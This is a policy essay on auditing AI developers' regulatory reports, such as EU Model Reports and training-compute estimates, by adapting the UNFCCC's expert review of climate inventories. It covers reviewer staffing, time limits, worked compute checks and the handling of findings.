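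The Model Report contains the most important information and is the hardest to compare. Signatories must explain how they identified, analysed and reduced each systemic risk, and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must include any reports from external evaluators. As GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out, they must also specify how they intend the model to behave. These requirements give every report roughly the same contents, but each company defines its own risk levels, so one company's second level may be equivalent to another's third. Risk estimates may be numbers, scores or verbal judgements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

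In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a voluntary questionnaire about the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries adopted in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima process. The OECD publishes companies' answers. The questionnaire's seven sections cover subjects such as risk evaluation, information security and content labelling. Most of the questions are open-ended, and they concern a company's practices rather than one model's results, so a reader can compare what two companies claim to do about security, but not how their models performed.

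| Format | Comparable across companies | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Types of input and output, number of parameters, energy in megawatt-hours | Training process and design choices, in free text; data size, if the units differ |
| EU public summary of training content | Categories of data, most-used websites | Exact amounts; descriptions of how the company processed the data |
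| EU Model Report | Which of the listed risks the company covered, and whether the required parts are there | Risk levels, test results and the argument that the risk is acceptable |
| OECD Hiroshima questionnaire | Whether a company answered a question and claims a given practice | How well the practice works, and results for any particular model |

The pattern is awkward for a regulator because the entries that are easiest to compare mostly describe the model's size and ingredients, while the information about its dangers is mostly in prose.

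### Reporting a method before anyone agrees on it

Companies can object that the climate format works only because the IPCC had already agreed on methods. Its guidelines contain calculation methods for every major source, default emission factors for countries without their own, and decision trees for choosing between simple and detailed methods. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities have no equivalent. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, mentions that top models often reach the maximum score on existing tests, that tests go out of date quickly, and that evaluators have no standard approach. The Commission partly agrees, since it expects external evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first. A common table could then do harm by inviting comparisons between unrelated results.

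The reply is that a format can fix what a company discloses about its method before anyone has settled which method is best. For each test of a dangerous capability, a table could have cells for:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were switched on
- the tools it could use, the number of attempts and the budget for each task
- the effort that went into getting the best performance, in staff days
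- who ran the test and how they scored the answers
- the score of a human expert or an earlier model on the same tasks.

Suppose one company reports a score of 10% on a hacking test and another reports 30%. The table shows that the first model had one attempt per task and the second had ten. If the first model had a 10% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, ten attempts would raise its score to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. In practice the increase would be smaller, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. But the first model may well be the more capable one, and the reviewer now knows to ask for a test of it with ten attempts per task.

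A small sample of raw results would also help. The Code of Practice requires at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five examples are too few to recalculate a score, but they may expose a faulty scoring script.

Climate reporting partly supports the reply, because its methods are less uniform than the objection implies. A country may use its own method if that method suits national circumstances better and is consistent with the guidelines, but it must explain the choice. If it lacks the resources to use the recommended method for an important source, it may use the simplest one, but it must document why.

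Some definitions also remain unsettled. *Emerging reporting and verification needs under the Paris Agreement* (Perugini, Pellis and colleagues, 2021) explains that countries count the emissions and removals of "managed" land as human-made, and that each country decides which of its land is managed. The total from all national inventories differs from the estimates of global models by 4 to 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, close to the annual emissions of the United States. Researchers attribute most of the difference to what the inventories and the models count as human-made. They could find this out because the definitions were stated.

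I think the reply succeeds for disclosure and fails for ranking.

A company can fill in every cell and still have chosen an easy test, and a table can't make the results of two different tests comparable. The cells will also go out of date as methods change. Changing them is slow in the climate regime. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) lists among the open questions how governments can update the reporting rules without reopening sensitive negotiations. A single regulator can revise a form much more easily, and could keep the old cells for a year or two so that readers can follow a trend.

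### A compute entry worked out in two ways

Take an invented model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. From the architecture, the estimate is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other route starts from the hardware. Suppose that the company used 20,000 chips for 90 days (7.776 million seconds), that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and that utilisation averaged 35%. The peak speed is close to that of Nvidia's H100 chip for 16-bit numbers. The estimate is then

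20,000 × (7.776 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware figure is about 13% higher, a small gap by the standards of the field. The Joint Research Centre compared the two methods for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It expects the hardware figure to be higher because it normally includes all the computation the chips did. A common source of the extra computation is that developers recompute some intermediate results to save memory. Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body, leave these repeated operations out of training compute.

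Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider may use either method if it judges the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a reported 4.8 × 10^25, the range is about 3.4 to 6.2 × 10^25. The hardware estimate falls inside this range, all of which is far above the EU threshold of 10^25. The margin matters more for smaller models, because a company could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The average gap of 1.4 times is also wider than the margin, which is a good reason to require both estimates, as the Joint Research Centre recommends.

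A second estimate is most useful for exposing large mistakes. If the company had left 40% of the tokens out of its count, the architecture figure would fall to 2.9 × 10^25, and the hardware figure would be almost twice as high. If the company had trained with 8-bit numbers but used the chip's 16-bit speed in the calculation, the hardware figure would be about half of what it should be.

The check fails if the two estimates are not independent. Developers often calculate utilisation by counting the tokens processed per second, converting them into operations with the same factor of six, and dividing by the peak speed. If a developer then puts that percentage into the hardware formula, it gets the architecture figure back. Perfect agreement may therefore be a reason for suspicion, and a reviewer should ask whether the 35% came from measurements of the chips or from the token count.

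Energy use is a rough third check. The 20,000 chips ran for 43.2 million chip-hours. If the company reported 10,000 megawatt-hours for training, each chip would have drawn about 230 watts on average, which is implausibly low for a chip rated at up to 700 watts. This check also requires a measured energy figure, but the EU form lets companies estimate energy from the computing resources they used.

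The entry in the report could look like this, with the rows below it showing two notation keys in use:

| Training stage | Reported FLOP | Method and inputs | Second estimate | Uncertainty | Explanation | Change since last report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 4.8 × 10^25 | Architecture: 6 × 4 × 10^11 active parameters × 2 × 10^13 tokens | 5.4 × 10^25, from hardware: 20,000 chips × 90 days × 10^15 FLOP per second × 35% measured utilisation | ±8%; second estimate ±10% | Second estimate is 13% higher because it includes recomputed operations | None (first report) |
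| Fine-tuning | IE | | | | Tokens are part of the main run's total | None (first report) |
| Generating private synthetic data | NE | | | | Incomplete logs; probably below 1% of the total | None (first report) |

The ±8% combines an invented 5% uncertainty in the token count with 6% for the formula, roughly the error the Joint Research Centre found when it compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. With these uncertainties the two ranges overlap, so the gap alone does not prove a mistake. The synthetic data deserve more attention, since a company with incomplete logs has to explain how it arrived at "below 1%".

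## Choosing and paying the reviewers

When a developer enters "NE" (not estimated) for the computing used to make synthetic data, the reviewer has to know roughly how much computing such data takes. Most people who know this work for AI developers. Climate review has a milder version of this problem, because the people who best understand emissions inventories are usually the officials who compile them. The UN has governments lend their officials to review one another's inventories.

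### How the UN forms a climate review team

Reviewers come from a roster of experts. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Experts gear up for new wave of climate reports under Paris Agreement* explains that a government's official contact for the climate talks nominates people to the roster, and they must then complete the relevant training. The courses are online and open to anyone. The exams take place in fixed periods, and candidates choose them by field of expertise. The UNFCCC's *BTR Reviewers Training Programme* (2026), the registration form for these exams, recommends taking no more than three per period.

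The secretariat then picks a team for each review. Under UNFCCC rules, the team needs an expert for each significant sector of the inventory, such as energy or agriculture, and people who can review climate policies, financial support and any trade in emission reductions. Each team has two lead reviewers, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and the secretariat aims for the same balance in the team as a whole. At least one member should speak the country's language, if possible. The same team may not review a country twice in a row. A review officer from the secretariat's staff supports the team.

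The secretariat pays travel and living expenses for experts from developing countries. Experts from developed countries must get this money from their government or employer, and the UN pays neither group for its time. In *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process*, Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019) blame this arrangement for experts who "disappear" after the review week and leave their colleagues to finish the report. They propose paying every reviewer once the work is complete, and estimate that this would cost about $4 million a year, some of which the UN already spends on travel. The UN paid experts on completion under the Clean Development Mechanism, an earlier carbon-credit scheme. The UNFCCC's *Terms of Reference* for experts on the Paris Agreement's carbon-credit mechanism also has sections on pay and performance evaluation.

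### How many days a review takes

The best available figures on workload come from Pulles, in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*. In early 2016 he asked about 200 reviewers and secretariat staff to estimate how long they spent on reviews of developed countries' inventories, and 46 replied. An in-country review, in which six experts visit one country, took about 150 working days in total. A centralised review, in which a larger team meets in Bonn and covers three to five countries, took about 83 days per country. Reviewing some 40 countries a year, about a fifth of them through visits, took around 4,000 days, and secretariat staff did about a quarter of that work. These figures exclude the time countries spent answering questions.

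A response rate of little more than 20% is a serious weakness. People who spent a lot of time on reviews may have been more likely to respond, which would make the estimates too high, although the busiest reviewers may have had no time for a questionnaire. Only six respondents had ever served as review officers, so the estimate for the secretariat comes from very few people.

Of the 150 days for an in-country review, 42 are more certain, because Pulles counted six full days in the review week for each of the six experts and the review officer. The other 108 days come from people's estimates of their preparation and follow-up. If those estimates were twice the true figure, the review would take 96 days. That is still a lot of work for one country's inventory, and Pulles doubted that it was worth it, since most changes in reported emissions stayed within the margin of uncertainty.

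### The predicted shortage and what happened

The Paris Agreement extended full reviews from about 40 countries to nearly every country. Hanle and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the first round of these reviews would need about three times as many experts as the reviews of 2017 and 2018, which had used 446. They also expected the secretariat, which had about 25 review officers, to need 98.

The roster had 1,939 names, but many of these people were not available in practice. Only 45% of the inventory experts had passed the required exams, and 73 countries had supplied no reviewers for the main reviews in three years. About 28% of the people the secretariat invited to inventory reviews declined. The forecast allowed for this by adding 28% to the number of experts needed, which is slightly too little. If 28% decline, the secretariat has to invite about 39% more people than it needs (1 ÷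 0.72 ≈ 1.39).

The forecast also assumed that all 184 members of the agreement at the time would report on schedule. Not all of them did, so the rush was smaller. The UNFCCC list of reviews shows three in 2024, 47 in 2025 and 32 in 2026 up to 19 May, 82 in all. Of these, 65 were in-country reviews, the more expensive kind. At least 47 of the 129 reports submitted by February 2026 were still waiting for a review in May, with the second round only months away.

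Hanle and colleagues assumed five to nine experts per country, which is consistent with the 335 places on 44 teams, or 7.6 per team, reported in the UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025). The supply of trained reviewers seems to have improved a good deal. Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025) reports that the secretariat had certified 1,700 review experts by June 2025.

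Money and time remained short. The newsletter reported that more and more experts from developed countries were declining to take part because of limited funding and other work. The UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025) asked governments to pay for their experts' participation and to release them from their normal duties for the whole review, including the writing of the report. In May 2026, plans for the rest of that year and for 2027 still depended on supplementary funding, according to the UNFCCC record of the lead reviewers' next meeting. One response has been to review countries in groups, as in Kigali that month, when a single review covered Rwanda, Malawi, Niger and Burkina Faso.

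Hanle and colleagues were therefore right about funding, though the numbers they forecast were too high. An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake made with the roster by assuming that everyone on a long list of qualified people has time to do reviews.

### Who could review a frontier developer

Climate reviewers are each other's peers. An official who compiles Brazil's inventory can review Japan's and learn useful ideas from it, and Hanle and colleagues count this learning among the main benefits of review. The closest equivalent in AI would be engineers at one company reviewing another company's report. They would be excellent at finding mistakes, but they would also learn a competitor's secrets and could gain from damaging its reputation.

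Every other group has a conflict of interest or a gap in its knowledge too:

| Possible reviewers | What they know | Main problem | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of rival developers | Current training and testing methods | They compete with the company under review | Ask them only general questions about methods |
| Former employees of developers | How a large training run works in practice | They may own shares, owe secrecy to their old employer or hope to return | Make them sell the shares; bar them from reviewing that company for some years |
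| University researchers | Test design and statistics | They may rely on developers for grants or computing, and few have trained a very large model | Publish their sources of funding |
| Staff of government AI institutes | Results from several companies' models | They may need developers' goodwill to get early access | Give the institute a legal right of access |
| Testing companies | How to run tests of dangerous capabilities | Developers are their customers | Have the regulator choose and pay them |

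AI review teams could make some use of rival developers' employees by borrowing a method from climate review. Hanle and colleagues describe advisory committees that help review teams interpret the IPCC guidelines. The team sends the committee a question without naming the country, the members answer individually, and the team makes its own decision. An AI team could ask engineers from several companies whether a certain way of counting operations is reasonable. But with so few frontier developers, the details of a question may reveal which one it concerns, so this would work only for fairly general questions.

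The EU already has two groups of possible reviewers. One is the staff of the AI Office. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Cybersecurity expertise is useful for checking how a company tested its model for hacking skills or how it protects the weights, but a biologist would need to review claims about biological weapons.

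The other group is the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The AI Act requires members to be independent of any AI provider and to declare their interests publicly. A strict reading of "independent" would exclude many of the people who know most, since even researchers who don't work in the industry may use free computing from a developer. Excluding members only from reviews of companies they have ties to would be more practical, because someone with a grant from one developer could still review the others.

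The panel is too small to do most of the reviewing. If each of its 60 members spent ten days a year on reviews, the 600 days would cover four reviews of the in-country size or seven of the centralised size. For climate reviews, Hanle and colleagues suggest that a standing group of specialists make the routine checks and write preliminary findings, which a smaller team of three to five outside experts would investigate and approve. This division of labour would also suit the AI Office, where the safety unit's staff could do the first part and panel members the second.

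### Trade secrets, clearance and pay

A reviewer who checks a compute figure may see the number of chips, the design of the model and the size of its training data, all of which a competitor would like to know. The AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the law to protect trade secrets, including source code. The regulator would also have to limit what each person sees. The expert on biological risks, for example, does not need to know the number of chips. Reviewers could read the most sensitive material at the company's office without taking copies, which would also make the regulator a less attractive target for hackers.

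These precautions slow the review and can weaken it. If one reviewer sees only the token count and another only the chip hours, nobody can compare the two estimates of training compute. At least one reviewer should therefore see all the inputs to a calculation.

Security clearance lets a person see government secrets, such as classified details of weapons that a test might involve, but it does not remove a financial interest in a developer. Clearance can take months and often depends on citizenship, so requiring it for the whole team would exclude many good reviewers when only a small part of the report would need it. One or two cleared members could review that part.

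The AI Office already has to recruit from a small pool. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which describes autumn 2025, reports that the Office's staff must be EU citizens, hiring takes several months and some candidates take other jobs while they wait. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles and pay more than the usual civil-service rates. At the time, it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical, and at least two people had moved there from the AI Office that year.

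According to Transformer, the AI Office's job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. A regulator cannot match that pay, but it may not need to, because some people accept less to work on safety or in public service. The greater risk is that a reviewer applies for a job at a company whose report they are reviewing. A waiting period before reviewers can join such a company would reduce this risk, but it would also make reviewing less attractive to people who are already giving up a lot of money.

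If developers hired their own reviewers, a reviewer who asked too many awkward questions might not get another contract. Hanle and colleagues suggest that countries that supply no experts should pay towards the reviews instead. A government could similarly charge AI developers a fee, perhaps based on the compute used to train their models, and choose and pay the reviewers itself.

### The workload for 30 models

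Suppose that a regulator has to review reports on 30 models a year and that each takes as long as a climate review in Pulles's survey:

30 × 83 = 2,490 working days, or 30 × 150 = 4,500 working days.

At 200 working days a year, this is about 12 to 23 full-time reviewers and coordinators. The reviews would occupy between about a third and just over half of a safety unit of 40, which also tests models and enforces rules. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the AI Office's safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people between them.

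Paying the reviewers is less of a problem. At a hypothetical rate of €1,000 a day, the reviews would cost €2.5 million to €4.5 million a year, about as much as a leading developer might pay a few of its best engineers.

An AI review could easily take longer than a climate review. Without agreed methods like the IPCC's, reviewers of a Model Report would often have to work out whether a test was any good. The review team would also need experts on several unrelated dangers. And companies may release several versions of a model in a year, each with changes that need checking.

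There are also reasons to expect less work. A Model Report covers one model, while an inventory covers a whole economy over more than 30 years. The same few companies would report repeatedly, usually with similar methods, so later reviews should go faster. Reviewers could also ignore small faults. Pulles proposed that climate teams skip any issue that would change the national total by less than a third or a half of its uncertainty range, if the inventory passes some basic checks. A similar rule would work for compute figures far above a legal threshold, but not for a missing test of a dangerous capability.

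The first few reviews would probably cost an amount near the top of the range or above it. How much the cost falls afterwards depends partly on whether the regulator copies the climate rule against using the same team twice in a row. A team that knows a company's methods works faster, but it may become too friendly with the company or stop questioning assumptions it accepted the year before. Replacing half the team each time would keep some of the knowledge and still bring in people who have not yet accepted the company's explanations.

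## Running a review from submission to published findings

A climate review team and the country under review hold most of their discussions in a single "review week". The team prepares questions in the months before it and writes up the findings in the months after. UNFCCC rules set a time limit for almost every step, so the procedure is easy to copy, although an AI regulator would have to work much faster.

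### The steps and their time limits

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the dates of the review week | Secretariat and country | At least 14 weeks before the review week |
| Put together the team | Secretariat | At least 10 weeks before |
| Send preliminary questions | Review team | At least 4 weeks before |
| Answer a question | Country | Within 2 weeks; 3 weeks for developing countries that need longer |
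| Give the country draft findings | Review team | By the end of the review week |
| Send the country a draft report | Review team, through the secretariat | Within 2 months of the review week |
| Comment on the draft | Country | Within 1 month; 3 months for developing countries that need longer |
| Finish the report | Review team | Within 1 month of receiving the comments |
| Publish the report online | Secretariat | No separate limit, but the team must finish within 12 months of the start |

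If everyone uses all the time allowed, about seven and a half months pass between the agreement on dates and the final report. A developing country that takes three months to comment adds another two months. The 12-month limit leaves some slack.

Full reviews have no separate completeness check. If the secretariat checked an inventory in a year without a biennial report, the next review team follows up on the secretariat's findings. Otherwise the team has to find any gaps itself while preparing its questions. An AI regulator would do better to start with a quick check by its own staff, who can spot missing entries without expertise in subjects such as biological weapons.

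If a country receives the preliminary questions four weeks before the review week and replies within two, the reviewers have two weeks to read the answers and can spend the review week on whatever is still unclear. At the end of that week, the country sees the draft findings, so its officials can correct misunderstandings before the team writes them into a report. The officials can make further corrections when they comment on the full draft. The team must take their comments into account but does not need their approval.

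### Choosing between the four formats

| Format | How it works | When the rules require or allow it | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-country | The team visits the country | For the first report, for at least two reports in ten years, and whenever the last review team recommends it or the country asks | The country is new to reporting, or the team needs to talk to many officials |
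| Centralised | The team meets in one place, usually Bonn, and may review several countries | For most other biennial reports | The country has reported before and its methods are familiar |
| Desk | Each reviewer works from home | At most once in five years, and never for the first report after a new target or the report on whether the country met its target | Little has changed since a thorough review, and the reviewers are experienced |
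| Simplified | Secretariat staff check the inventory without a review team | In years when the country owes an inventory but no biennial report | The aim is to find gaps and unexplained changes cheaply |

Developing countries that need flexibility may replace a visit with a centralised review, but the rules encourage them to accept the visit. Costa Rica had one in October 2025, according to the UNFCCC report on its review.

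The three full formats all use five or six experts per country. Hanle and colleagues give typical teams of six experts for a visit to one country, 12 for a desk review of two countries, and 15 to 17 for a centralised review of three. A visit costs more because the team has to travel separately for each country and because it takes more working days, as Pulles found in a survey.

An in-country review allows direct contact between officials and reviewers. PATPA suggests using the visit to settle open questions in person. More local officials also learn from the reviewers than they would without a visit. AI developers need this teaching less, but a visit would still suit material that is too sensitive to leave the company's office.

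Desk reviews have mostly disappointed, despite their apparent low cost. Hanle and colleagues report that reviewers struggled to stay committed and to get information from countries. Experts were also reluctant to take part, because they had to put off their normal work while still at their own desks and received no daily allowance. By 2019 the secretariat used the format for only about four reports a year.

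In a simplified review, the secretariat has six weeks to send the country a draft, the country has four weeks to comment, and the secretariat has another four to publish the result. The experts who lead review teams considered the 2025 round efficient and timely, according to the UNFCCC record of their September 2025 meeting. In May 2026 they asked that the next round, in 2027, check consistency over time for only the latest five years. They also want the secretariat to test a few AI tools for assessing the written part of an inventory.

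The most promising model for AI reports is probably the mixed approach the EU uses to check its own members' emissions. Hanle and colleagues describe two teams that work side by side in one place and cover 29 countries in a week, followed by visits only where the results call for them. An AI regulator could similarly review all of a year's Model Reports together, which would make differences between companies easier to see, and then visit the companies whose answers left important questions unanswered. It should probably also visit any company reporting for the first time.

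### How a gap becomes a finding

Recommendations concern mandatory rules and encouragements concern optional ones, so the label does not show how serious a problem is. The UNFCCC report on the European Union contains 28 findings, including 23 recommendations. One recommendation concerns references to EU legislation that is no longer in force. Another concerns the EU's failure to give estimated effects for more than seven of its 54 climate measures. A count of recommendations would give these two problems the same weight.

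An explanation can change the finding. Suppose that a country uses the simplest method for an important source of emissions, when the guidelines call for a better one. Under the lead reviewers' guidance of September 2025, there are three possible outcomes:

- If the report explains that the country lacked the resources for a better method, the team encourages it to try to use one.
- If the country gives this explanation only during the review, the team also recommends adding it to the report.
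- If the country never explains its choice, the team recommends using a suitable method or documenting the reason for not doing so.

Flexibility for developing countries can change the finding in two ways. In some cases it reduces what they must report. For example, their latest inventory year may be three years before submission instead of two, so the team makes no finding about a three-year gap but recommends improvement if the gap is four years. In other cases it makes a mandatory rule optional, so a country that uses it to leave out its emissions projections gets an encouragement instead of a recommendation.

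Reviewers list capacity-building needs separately from these findings. For example, a missing table is a reporting fault, but the lack of trained statisticians that may have caused it is a capacity-building need. Early teams had mixed up the two, so the lead reviewers' guidance of May 2026 asks teams to combine related needs into a short list and set priorities in consultation with the country.

### How lead reviewers keep teams consistent

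Each team's two lead reviewers coordinate its questions, make sure the answers reach the report, and give priority to problems that earlier reviews raised. Lead reviewers from all the teams also meet once a year to agree how to treat difficult cases. The UNFCCC record of their May 2026 meeting shows that 87 of the 105 invited experts took part. They agreed on guidance for eight issues and postponed two.

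Missing tables were one of the eight. If a country describes something in prose when a rule requires a table, the team recommends that it provide the table. A table in the wrong format counts as missing, and a late one may too. But a country gets no recommendation if it puts the correct tables in the body of its report or makes them without the official software. The team may only point out that using the software would help reviewers. The guidance thus distinguishes missing information from information that is only inconvenient for reviewers to use.

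Another issue was conditional targets. Some countries promise to cut emissions further if they receive money or technology, but do not spell out the conditions. Reviewers may ask what the conditions are, but the country decides whether they have been met. If it says they have, the team assesses progress as it would for any other target. If they have been met only in part or not at all, the team writes that progress depends on the conditions, unless the country asks for an assessment anyway.

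This is a poor rule for AI. Suppose a developer promises to protect its weights better once its models can carry out a serious cyberattack. Under the climate rule, the developer alone would judge whether a model had reached that point, and reviewers could not question its judgement. Outsiders have more reason to check this judgement than almost anything else in the report.

Between meetings, the secretariat collects questions from teams and countries in "knowledge hubs", advises teams, and keeps a database of issues from past reviews. The lead reviewers credit the hubs with making reports more consistent. Even so, teams had carried out about 80 reviews by the time the lead reviewers agreed on the May guidance, and the countries reviewed by then may have received different findings for the same fault. An AI regulator would have far fewer reports to learn from, so it might not meet some of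 the difficult cases for years. It could meet them sooner by having two teams review the same invented report before the first real one arrives.

### Following one finding in the EU's report

One of the review team's findings on the EU's first biennial transparency report concerned land use, the sector that covers emissions and removals from forests, farmland and other land.

In its inventory document, the EU reported the uncertainty of its land-use estimates by category and gas. The review team compared these figures with those in the 2023 inventory and found that the uncertainty of the sector's total had risen from 39.9% to 52.7%, and the uncertainty of its trend over time from 17.7% to 29.4%. The document contained no explanation for either increase.

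The team asked the EU to explain the increase. The EU replied that much of it came from Sweden, which had not reported any uncertainty estimates for land use in 2024. The EU had filled the gap with the highest average uncertainty found in any other member state.

In its finding, the team recommended that the EU describe how it calculates uncertainty, including how it fills gaps. It added that explaining changes in the uncertainty estimates could make future documents more transparent.

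Sweden had left something out, and the EU had made a cautious assumption. Without the reviewers' question, a reader could easily have concluded that Europe's knowledge of its forests had got worse. The reviewers could spot the problem by comparing the report with the previous one, without knowing anything about Swedish forests.

But the 52.7% remained in the EU's report. A better figure would have to come from Sweden, and the reviewers recommended only that the EU provide an explanation, which it could do by describing the same gap-filling next time.

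### An AI report put through the same steps

Suppose a regulator adopts this procedure with shorter time limits. Its staff check a submission for completeness in the first week, and the reviewers send questions in the second. The developer has two weeks to reply. The reviewers meet the developer in week five and give it draft findings, then send a draft report in week seven. They receive comments in week nine and publish the report in week ten.

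The submission is invented and has three problems. It contains the two compute estimates worked out earlier, which differ by 13%. It gives no result for a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons when its safeguards are off. The hacking test, in which the model solved 20 of 100 tasks, used a version from before the last six weeks of fine-tuning. A simple program could find the first two problems. A reviewer finds the third by comparing the version number beside the test with that of the released model.

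In this example, the rules require both compute estimates, every test result and use of the released version. Explaining a gap of less than 30% between the estimates is optional.

| Problem | Question | Reply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compute estimates differ by 13%, which the report attributes to repeated operations | What share of operations did the chips repeat? Did the 35% utilisation come from measurements of the chips? | They repeated about 12%. The utilisation figure comes from chip measurements, and an extract from the logs is attached. | Encouragement to state the share of repeated operations |
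| The result of the biology test is missing | Has anyone run this test on any version of the model? If so, please send every result. If not, why not? | Nobody has run it. The contractor had no time before the release, and the cell should have read "NE". | Recommendation to run the test and report the result, or to enter "NE" and give the reason |
| The hacking test used an earlier version | What changed in the last six weeks? What results do you have for the released version? | The changes mostly affected style and refusals. We repeated 20 of the tasks, and the released version solved seven. The earlier version had solved four of the same 20. These results are confidential. | Recommendation to repeat the full test on the released version and report both scores |

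The reply about compute resolves the question, because adding 12% to 4.8 × 10^25 gives about 5.4 × 10^25, which is the hardware estimate. A more exact answer would not change the developer's duties, since both figures are far above the EU threshold.

The question about the biology test is deliberately broad. If the reviewers asked only about the released model, the developer could truthfully say it hadn't run the test and not mention a worrying result from an earlier version.

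The finding is weaker than the question because, following climate practice, it lets the developer enter "NE" with a reason. The developer can therefore follow every recommendation without running the test. That is tolerable for a minor source of emissions but hard to defend for a test of a dangerous capability. The regulator could remove the "NE" option, but that would impose a duty to test, which goes beyond a duty to report and needs a basis in law.

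The hacking result is harder to interpret. With only 20 tasks, the sampling error is about 20 percentage points either way, so solving seven tasks instead of four could be chance. It could also mean that the final fine-tuning made the model considerably better at hacking, contrary to what the developer believes. The reviewers can ask for the full test, but climate-style rules don't allow them to say whether a score of 35% would be too dangerous for release. Their work ends when the report is published, even if the developer later ignores all three findings.

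### Where reviews usually go wrong

Reviewers can spend too much time on trivial issues. Hanle and colleagues, who have long experience of climate reviews, observe that experts often feel obliged to record every problem they find. They want teams to be free to overlook unimportant faults and conclude that a country's reporting is good enough. Countries have asked for something similar. *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), by the German development agency GIZ, describes a meeting of about 80 practitioners in Bangkok. It includes complaints that reviewers ask too many questions and a request for guidance on what is "good enough". These views came from people whose reports were under review, so some of the questions they disliked may have been useful.

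An AI regulator could ask reviewers to sort their findings by consequence before they write the report. A fault that could put a model above a legal threshold, or change the conclusion about a danger, belongs in the published findings. The rest could go to the developer in a separate list. In the example above, the encouragement about repeated operations would probably go on that list.

Inconsistency between review teams is harder to solve. In 2015 developed countries began using a rule that lets them leave out very small sources. Three years later, according to Hanle and colleagues, reviewers were still applying it inconsistently. Some participants in the GIZ meeting also thought reviewers did not always know the rules well.

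Even a single review report can be inconsistent. The EU review team found no methods in the inventory for estimating emissions from burning waste. The EU replied that waste burning was not a "key" (most important) category, but accepted that it had described the methods for glass production, which was not key either. The team then recommended that the EU describe its methods for all *key* categories. Read literally, the recommendation does not cover waste burning, the gap that prompted it. Somebody outside the team should read each finding before publication and check whether following it would fix the problem.

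Reports are often late, by widely varying amounts. Reviewers visited Denmark and Ireland in the same week, ending on 2 May 2025. The UNFCCC report on Denmark is dated 22 October 2025, nearly six months later. The UNFCCC (2026) report on Ireland is dated 2 June 2026, 13 months after the visit and only seven months before Ireland's second biennial report was due. The time limits allow four months for this part of the process. The secretariat can meet them, as it did with the UNFCCC (2026) report on Portugal, which appeared in July 2026, a little over three months after the review week.

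Hanle and colleagues attribute delays in earlier climate reviews to reviewers' other work, long follow-up discussions with countries, a shortage of experts, and secretariat staff who were busy with climate negotiations. Delays cause further delays, because reviewers have to remember discussions from months before and may receive the next submission before they finish the last one. Shorter reports with tick boxes and standard wording for common faults would help. In AI, a report that takes 13 months could easily appear after the developer has replaced the model.

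The last common failure is that a good answer to the reviewers never reaches the public. In four findings, the team reviewing the EU recorded that information was missing from the inventory document and that the EU had supplied most or all of it during the review. Three of these findings concerned detailed emissions estimates for road transport, coal mining, and the venting and flaring of gas, and the fourth concerned limestone spread on farmland. In each case the team recommended including the information in future. The reviewers had what they needed in 2025, but someone who read only the EU's report and the published findings still did not have the figures.

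Waiting for the next report is reasonable for a country, which reports on the same coal mines every year, but it works badly for AI because the next report may cover a different model. A regulator could require the developer to publish a corrected report, with the changes marked, before it closes the review. It could also limit the kinds of information that a developer may keep confidential. Under the climate rules, a country "should" give a reason for confidentiality, but the rules do not list acceptable reasons. In the example, a narrower rule could let the developer withhold the hacking tasks, since publishing them would spoil the test, but require it to disclose that the released version had solved seven out of 20.

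## What to do when a report is late, incomplete or false

A regulator has five main options when a developer ignores a review finding:

- Repeat the finding in the next review. This costs almost nothing, but a developer that ignored the first finding can ignore the second.
- Publish the failure. This works on companies that care about their reputation, provided that customers or journalists notice.
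- Offer help, if the developer lacks skill or staff.
- Pass the case to a body with powers that the reviewers lack. This takes time, and somebody has to decide which cases to pass on.
- Penalise the developer with a fine or the loss of a right, such as the right to sell the model.

The Paris Agreement relies on the first four. Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, also had penalties, so the two treaties allow a rough comparison.

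### How the Paris committee pursues missing reports

Article 15 of the Paris Agreement created a 12-member compliance committee that must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. If a country fails to submit a mandatory report, the committee opens a case without needing the country's permission. It checks only whether the required information has arrived.

The first biennial transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024. The committee took no action on eleven countries that missed the deadline, because they submitted their reports before it met in April 2025. It opened cases on 37 others. According to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), 30 of the 37 had not submitted an emissions inventory and 33 had not reported progress towards their targets. Two developed countries had not reported the support they gave to other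 countries.

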